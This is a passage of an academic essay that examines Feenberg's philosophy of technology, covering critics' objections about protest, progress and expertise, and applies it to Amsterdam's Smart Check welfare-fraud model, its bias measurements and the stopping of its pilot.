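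But Johnson also reports that in 1970 Phil Myers, the president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, spoke in favour of that year's Clean Air Act. At least one prominent expert was therefore already on the public's side, so the industry was not simply forced to give way. Myers argued that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car, so the government had to shape the market. Persuasion alone might therefore have failed, because even a buyer who fully agreed with the protesters had little reason to pay for cleaner air that everyone would breathe.

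Feenberg overstates the result when he says concerns about pollution have "disappeared as an issue". In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that switched on their full emission controls only during tests. Feenberg himself lists Volkswagen among the firms that profit from their autonomy at the public's expense. The requirement to control emissions was in the textbooks and the law, but engineers used their skills to evade it. A cleaner engine also doesn't shorten the distances people have to drive.

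### How much has protest changed?

Thomas thinks Feenberg is too optimistic about what protest has achieved. Environmental damage continues at a dangerous pace even though the public knows about it. Feenberg writes that ownership is only one of many resources, but Thomas replies that wealth is becoming more concentrated and that owners will probably decide much of what happens next. He adds that including more people's interests in design is "an aspiration not a fact". Concretization describes a good outcome, but Thomas does not see what force in it would bring that outcome about.

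The continuing damage does not prove that protest has failed, since the damage might have been worse without it. But Feenberg also needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without protest, because he says that the public's influence on technology has been positive on the whole. He believes a proper history of engineering, environmental and medical reforms would confirm this. However, he gives only a handful of successes, and these cannot show how often protesters lose.

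Chapter 4, on the Internet, gives Thomas's point about ownership more weight. In it, Feenberg replies to two critics. Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media theorist, argues that online platforms exploit their users, whose unpaid activity produces data for sale. Jodi Dean, a political theorist, thinks that online debate keeps messages circulating without much effect on people in power. Feenberg admits that the Internet has become commercial, that companies and governments use it for surveillance, and that it can isolate people from opposing views. But he denies that people who debate public issues online are, like workers, struggling over surplus value, and he insists that "[h]uman action, not technology, will decide the future of the Internet".

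Westerman finds this largely persuasive but suspects that sceptics will think Feenberg understates the dangers. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg moves closer to the sceptics, writing that a few corporations have turned much of the Internet into "just another propaganda apparatus". This is consistent with chapter 4, because he blames corporate control and not the technology, but the owners still mostly won. In the same book, he concedes that the fossil fuel industry has so far withstood any amount of scientific evidence, and by 2023 he could see no improvement without "much weaker capitalist institutions". On this later view, protest needs a change in the distribution of power that it may not be able to produce by itself.

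Susen also objects that Feenberg treats most or all protests as if they were ultimately about technology. As with the charge of determinism, Feenberg can reply that the technosystem is wider than technology, so it includes campaigns over wages or police discipline. But if every rule that an office applies belongs to the technosystem, then a campaign for same-sex marriage is also a struggle over the technosystem, because officials issue marriage licences. That may be true, but it explains little about why people campaigned. Feenberg is more modest in *Critical Constructivism*, where he says that issues such as privacy and the environment are "certainly not the only important ones".

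### Progress without a single history

In the book's conclusion, Feenberg replies to the philosopher Amy Allen. Her book *The End of Progress* (2016) criticises Habermas and Honneth for justifying their values by a story of historical learning that leads up to modern Europe. Colonial powers used similar stories to call other peoples backward. Allen rejects progress as a fact about the past but keeps it as a goal for the future. She argues that people can remain committed to freedom and equality while accepting that their reasons for these values come from a particular context.

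Feenberg agrees that progress is local but is surprised that Allen sets science and technology aside. His essay in the exchange uses the Black Lives Matter protests as an example. He argues that racist attitudes are difficult to change, so reformers should concentrate on body cameras, training in the use of force and effective discipline, which could protect people whatever an individual officer believes. This would be the kind of local progress Allen wants, achieved through changes in the technosystem.

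He also disputes Honneth's view that moral advances last because people remember them. He says the abolition of slavery has lasted because schools, laws, the economy and technology now depend on it so thoroughly that "regression is inconceivable". This is too strong, since Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work, many of them in modern factories. Technical arrangements can make a moral advance harder to reverse, but that case suggests that a government can also adapt them to reverse it.

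Allen replied that she had left technology out partly because she lacked expertise in it, and that she was writing more about how critics justify their values than about progress itself. She welcomed Feenberg's argument as an "important extension" of her own. She also asked what, if anything, follows morally from the worldwide adoption of European science and technology. Feenberg had called this adoption remarkable but had already granted that no conclusion about values follows from it.

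Susen's remaining objection is that Feenberg gives no systematic criteria for telling progress from its imitations. Concretization alone cannot distinguish them. A doorbell with a camera combines several functions in one device and may please the householder, the police and the manufacturer, but nobody has asked the people it films on the pavement. Feenberg says that progress is achieved through struggle against injustice, which would direct attention to those people but would not settle whether filming them is unjust. When McCarthy asked about the basis of his values, Feenberg named human flourishing, democracy and human rights, and said he had never needed an absolute foundation for them. He may be right, but Susen is asking for less than a foundation. He wants a way to decide when these values conflict, as privacy and safety do with the doorbell.

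### Who judges the protesters?

In the 2023 interview, Feenberg explains why observers should take protesters seriously. Sociologists of science had argued for treating both sides of an old controversy even-handedly. Joseph Priestley, for example, lost his dispute with Antoine Lavoisier over phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, but he had serious arguments and was not irrational. Feenberg proposes a similar "symmetry of program and anti-program". A program is a plan that organises people and things into a system, and an anti-program is a conflicting plan within the same network. In a factory, the owner and the union leader both give orders, and an observer should not assume that the owner's plan is the rational one just because the law backs the owner.

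Feenberg takes the term "anti-program" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who applied it to things as well as people, so that rust on a roof could be an anti-program. Feenberg restricts it to people. He wants it to counter the belief that experts know everything and the public is merely ignorant.

Feenberg accepts that treating two sides equally at the start does not show which is right, and he refuses to treat the QAnon conspiracy theory as equal to the work of scientists and responsible journalists. He therefore needs a way to distinguish protests that correct experts from protests that are simply mistaken. Opposition to vaccination is the hardest case, because its supporters are lay people who report harm to their children and distrust the medical profession. Feenberg says that their protest goes on indefinitely because medicine cannot assimilate their ideas, whereas engineers could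 do so with the demand for cleaner air.

If lay criticism is tested by whether experts adopt it, experts judge their own critics. A justified protest can also fail this test before experts accept it. Carmakers at first rejected the demand for cleaner air, and hospitals long kept partners out of delivery rooms, so both protests would have failed at that stage. Legislation cannot replace the experts' verdict either, because governments can also be mistaken. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, became US health secretary and dismissed every member of the committee that advises the government on vaccination. His political success does not show that vaccines are harmful.

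Feenberg has better tests. He compares science to plumbing, a craft with skills that other practitioners can check, and he advises people to be suspicious when somebody stands to make money. The advice about money is not enough by itself, since opponents of vaccination say the same about drug companies. Applied together, though, the two tests count against those opponents, because researchers in many countries, with different employers, have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and have not found one. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg also says that a challenge must "uncover actual problems capable of solution". Air pollution in cities met this condition, since the air really was dirty and engineers could do something about it. Vaccines don't cause autism, so there is no such problem for a redesign to solve.

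On this reading, experts have the main say on whether a vaccine causes an illness, though other experts must be able to check their work. They have no similar authority over how much risk is acceptable, what doctors should tell parents, or who should pay when a vaccine injures someone. Parents' complaints have had some effect on such questions. In 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, the US Congress created a scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines, and in the 1990s American doctors switched to a version of that vaccine with fewer side effects. Feenberg is therefore wrong to treat the protest as a single idea that the medical profession must accept or reject, because the profession could respond to some of the complaints while rejecting the claim about autism.

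Feenberg is "not convinced" that democratic interventions should have institutions of their own, such as a permanent body in which lay people and experts could sort out their disagreements. He says law and government need such institutions, but technical work is too specialised, complex and time-consuming for the same arrangements. He puts more trust in protests, lawsuits and boycotts than in citizen juries. This is hard to reconcile with *Critical Constructivism*, where he describes the demand for democratization as a claim for "formal recognition" of what non-experts contribute. Perhaps he wants institutions to recognise the results of protest without organising the protest itself.

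Even so, his preferred methods depend on independent courts to hear lawsuits and a government that permits protest. Feenberg makes a similar point about the Soviet Union, where users had no way to protest against makers and the environment suffered terrible contamination. Lawsuits and boycotts also favour people with money, time and allies. The residents of Flint had a scientist to help them, and a group without one might know just as well that something was wrong but be unable to prove it.

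## What does the theory show about public administration that uses AI?

Feenberg says little about AI in *Technosystem*, which Thomas considers a gap. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg discusses the large internet platforms and argues that once a few corporations controlled the Internet, they produced one invention after another for harvesting personal data. This claim is about companies and surveillance, so anyone who applies his concepts to a government office that uses AI is extending the theory, and the conclusions should not be attributed to Feenberg.

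Feenberg's theory extends naturally to public administration that uses AI, because administration is part of the technosystem. But he describes administration as applying rules to cases, which some AI models do not do.

### From a rule to a score

Suppose an office accepts benefit applications only within thirty days of a job loss. A rejected applicant can see what to dispute. She may say that her letter arrived on the twenty-ninth day, or that the office counted from the wrong date. She may also say that thirty days is too short for people who were in hospital. This last argument is a reflective judgement because it starts from one person's case and proposes a better rule.

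To train a model on past cases, developers collect old applications and what investigators found in each. A program works out which characteristics tended to accompany a bad outcome and how much weight to give each one. It then uses these weights to score every new applicant, and the office investigates those whose score passes a threshold. The program may give weight to having several addresses, although no official ever wrote that this deserves suspicion. An applicant can correct the number of addresses if it is wrong, but if it is right, she has no stated reason to dispute, because the weight comes from a pattern in other people's files.

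People still decided which old cases to use, what counted as a bad outcome, which characteristics to give the program and where to put the threshold. In Feenberg's terms, these choices are the model's design code. They are as open to dispute as the thirty days, but they are recorded in technical documents that few applicants will read.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam took unusual care in trying to build such a model, called Smart Check, to screen applications for welfare benefits. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published what they had learned from the city's code, its documents and the people involved. The project's history comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and most of the measurements from Lighthouse Reports'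 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

A caseworker reads each application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of the investigations of new applications find nothing wrong, but payments may be late while they are under way. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and intended it to eventually take over this screening from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

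Employees would still decide on the benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate it, and an employee from another department would make the decision.

The written rules on who qualified for benefits stayed in force. Smart Check was meant to replace a caseworker's hunch about whom to investigate, and applicants had never had a stated rule to dispute about that. Control over whom to suspect had been spread among many caseworkers, but the model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. A manager who lowered that number would have sent more people to investigators across the whole city at once. In Feenberg's account, test scores gave school administrators similar control over teachers.

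### Four ways to count mistakes

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score. An applicant could therefore learn that her number of addresses had counted against her, but not the justification for counting it.

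The city tested whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. The result depended on how the city counted mistakes, as these figures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model show.

| Measure | Dutch nationality | No Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
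| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures and Dutch nationals on the last, where a flag against a Dutch national was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Officials had to choose between the measures. Based on the figures, about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants in the data, and 40 of every 100 others, had submitted nothing worth investigating. Suppose engineers equalize the second measure by adjusting the model until it wrongly flags 10 of every 100 people in both groups. A Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate then has a 10 in 53 chance of being flagged, about 19%, while for the other group the chance is 10 in 40, or 25%. As long as the share of applicants with nothing to investigate differs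 between the groups and the model wrongly flags anyone, the second and third measures cannot both be equal.

This illustrates underdetermination better than Feenberg's refrigerators do, because no further evidence about Smart Check would settle which measure the city should use. Even the 53 and the 40 depended on people's opinions, because the city admitted that its labels for past cases were open to subjective interpretation. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought that questions such as "What is bias?" were political or ethical and couldn't be answered with a checkbox.

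### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag a person with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. It also made more mistakes against men than against women. Staff then compared the model with their own caseworkers, a step the Pulitzer Center article describes as rare. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

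Feenberg's formal and substantive biases are hard to separate in this case. The model applied one formula to everyone, which suggests formal bias. But it learned the formula from earlier investigations, and if those involved prejudice, the model passed on a substantive bias, as redlining maps did. The caseworkers' results make it unlikely that the model merely copied the caseworkers, so the source of its bias is unclear.

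Engineers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This almost closed the gap between the two groups, but not the gap between men and women. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew, but the city had not tested for differences by parenthood.

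In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It now made more mistakes against Dutch nationals and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than the old procedure did, and was hardly better at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

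### A demand that engineers could not build

The city had consulted welfare recipients long before this. In autumn 2021 staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the designers to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council asked the city to end the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council had written that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

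Up to a point, this exchange fits Feenberg's account of protest. Council members represented people who knew what an investigation was like, they explained their objections in terms that officials could understand, and experts turned some of those objections into a specification. But the experts could not turn the demand to stop into a specification. Feenberg writes that political testimony about technology may look antagonistic but aims "not at victory or compromise but at innovation". That describes people who want a cleaner car, but the council did not want a better Smart Check. *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022) proposes moving towards an "agonistic" philosophy of technology, a term that political theorists use for views that treat conflict as a permanent part of politics. Such a view could more easily accommodate a flat refusal.

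Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, also opposed the project, but he suggested something that engineers could build. He asked why the city did not make an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. His question points to a formal bias that no comparison between nationalities could detect. Smart Check could help the city avoid overpaying people, but it could not help anyone who had never applied, because it assessed only applications.

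### Wolff's objection

Wolff's main objection to Feenberg is that some biases can survive a successful protest. Protesters have to phrase a complaint in terms that experts recognise, and they learn those terms from practices that the technosystem has already shaped. Unequal treatment is easy to complain about in these terms because someone can count it, but a system's purpose is harder to object to. Protesters may therefore win an argument about substantive bias while the formal bias remains, and their victory makes the system look fairer. Wolff calls this the "emancipation paradox", Azmanova's term for how people who succeed within a system add to its legitimacy.

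Some of what happened in Amsterdam supports Wolff. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the corrected model, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." In the Algorithm Register, the city also listed equal treatment among the model's advantages. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the project followed the Responsible AI guidelines, which recommend audits for bias, outside advice and consultation. All this made the project easier to defend but did not answer the council's objection. Feenberg warns that focusing only on designers' ethical responsibilities is no solution, because excluding workers and communities has already biased the designs and the technical disciplines.

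The end of the pilot is harder to reconcile with the paradox. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot on the basis of the same test for bias that had allowed it to begin. He told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". If arguments about unequal treatment only protected such systems, Smart Check would probably have survived.

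But the investigations continued. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this difficult because stopping the model meant returning to a biased procedure. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the old procedure discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. Wolff's objection is therefore much stronger as an account of what happened to the wider system than of what happened to the model.

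### What opening the black box achieved

Wolff thinks that demands for transparency can have the same effect, and draws on two books from 2018. In *If...Then*, the media scholar Taina Bucher criticises the habit of calling algorithms black boxes, because the phrase implies that the problem is a lack of knowledge, which disclosure would fix. It also lets people in charge excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In *New Dark Age*, the writer James Bridle argues that in the debate over mass surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, campaigners for transparency shared the spies' belief that one hidden piece of information would make everything better. Bridle adds that people who wait for conclusive proof may do nothing in the meantime.

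Smart Check was about as open as a government model gets. The city released several versions to the journalists. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals. The problem with parents came to light this way, so giving outsiders access was useful.

It also showed how little an applicant could have found out alone. Residents of Flint could see and smell that something was wrong with their water. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged would experience one investigation, and could not tell from it that the model made more mistakes about people like her. Bucher found that Facebook users develop their own ideas about how the news feed works, but they see it every day. Someone who applies for welfare once has little to learn from. This is a difficulty for Feenberg's reliance on everyday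 experience, because the Participation Council could know from experience that investigations were harmful, but needed statistics to find out which groups suffered most from the model's mistakes.

Yet the council could make its argument about proportion without access to the code. The argument relied on an estimate of how common fraud was and on knowledge of what investigators do. Bucher and Bridle are right to this extent, because critics who waited for the code before objecting would have missed a good argument that was available from the start. Disclosure also does not guarantee that the public gets the important facts. The Algorithm Register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, gives the model's status as "out of use", but it still lists the model's superiority to staff as an advantage and does not mention the results of the pilot.

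### When protest comes too late

Feenberg acknowledges in *Technosystem* that most democratic interventions are "a posteriori", meaning they come after a technology's release. Thomas worries that this may be too late for technologies as powerful as AI. Feenberg repeats in his later essay that public demands "almost always" come afterwards, but he does not treat this as an objection.

In Amsterdam, lay people objected in time. The Participation Council asked the city to stop about a year before the pilot, but it could only advise. Elected city councillors had even less influence at that stage, since they heard about the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Feenberg doubts that democratic interventions need institutions of their own, but this case suggests that they sometimes do. A committee of recipients with the power to refuse a pilot could have ended Smart Check in 2022, without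 a protest or a lawsuit.

Even such a committee could not have known everything in advance. The tests before the pilot suggested that the correction had worked, and only real applications showed that the bias had returned in another form. In Cursor's April 2026 article *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts makes the general point that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. She would rather address its deeper causes than optimise a model afterwards. So lay people can reject a system on principle before anyone uses it, but evidence of its actual bias may not be available until it is in use. A short pilot in which staff check every flag can provide that evidence with fairly few resources, although the applicants in it are real people.

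An earlier Dutch scandal did much more harm. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the whole government resigned in 2021.

Neither case fully tests Thomas's fear, which is about technologies far more powerful than a risk score. Officials could stop using either algorithm whenever they chose. But the childcare scandal suggests that protest can come too late even when a technology is easy to withdraw, because the families were already in debt when the protest came.
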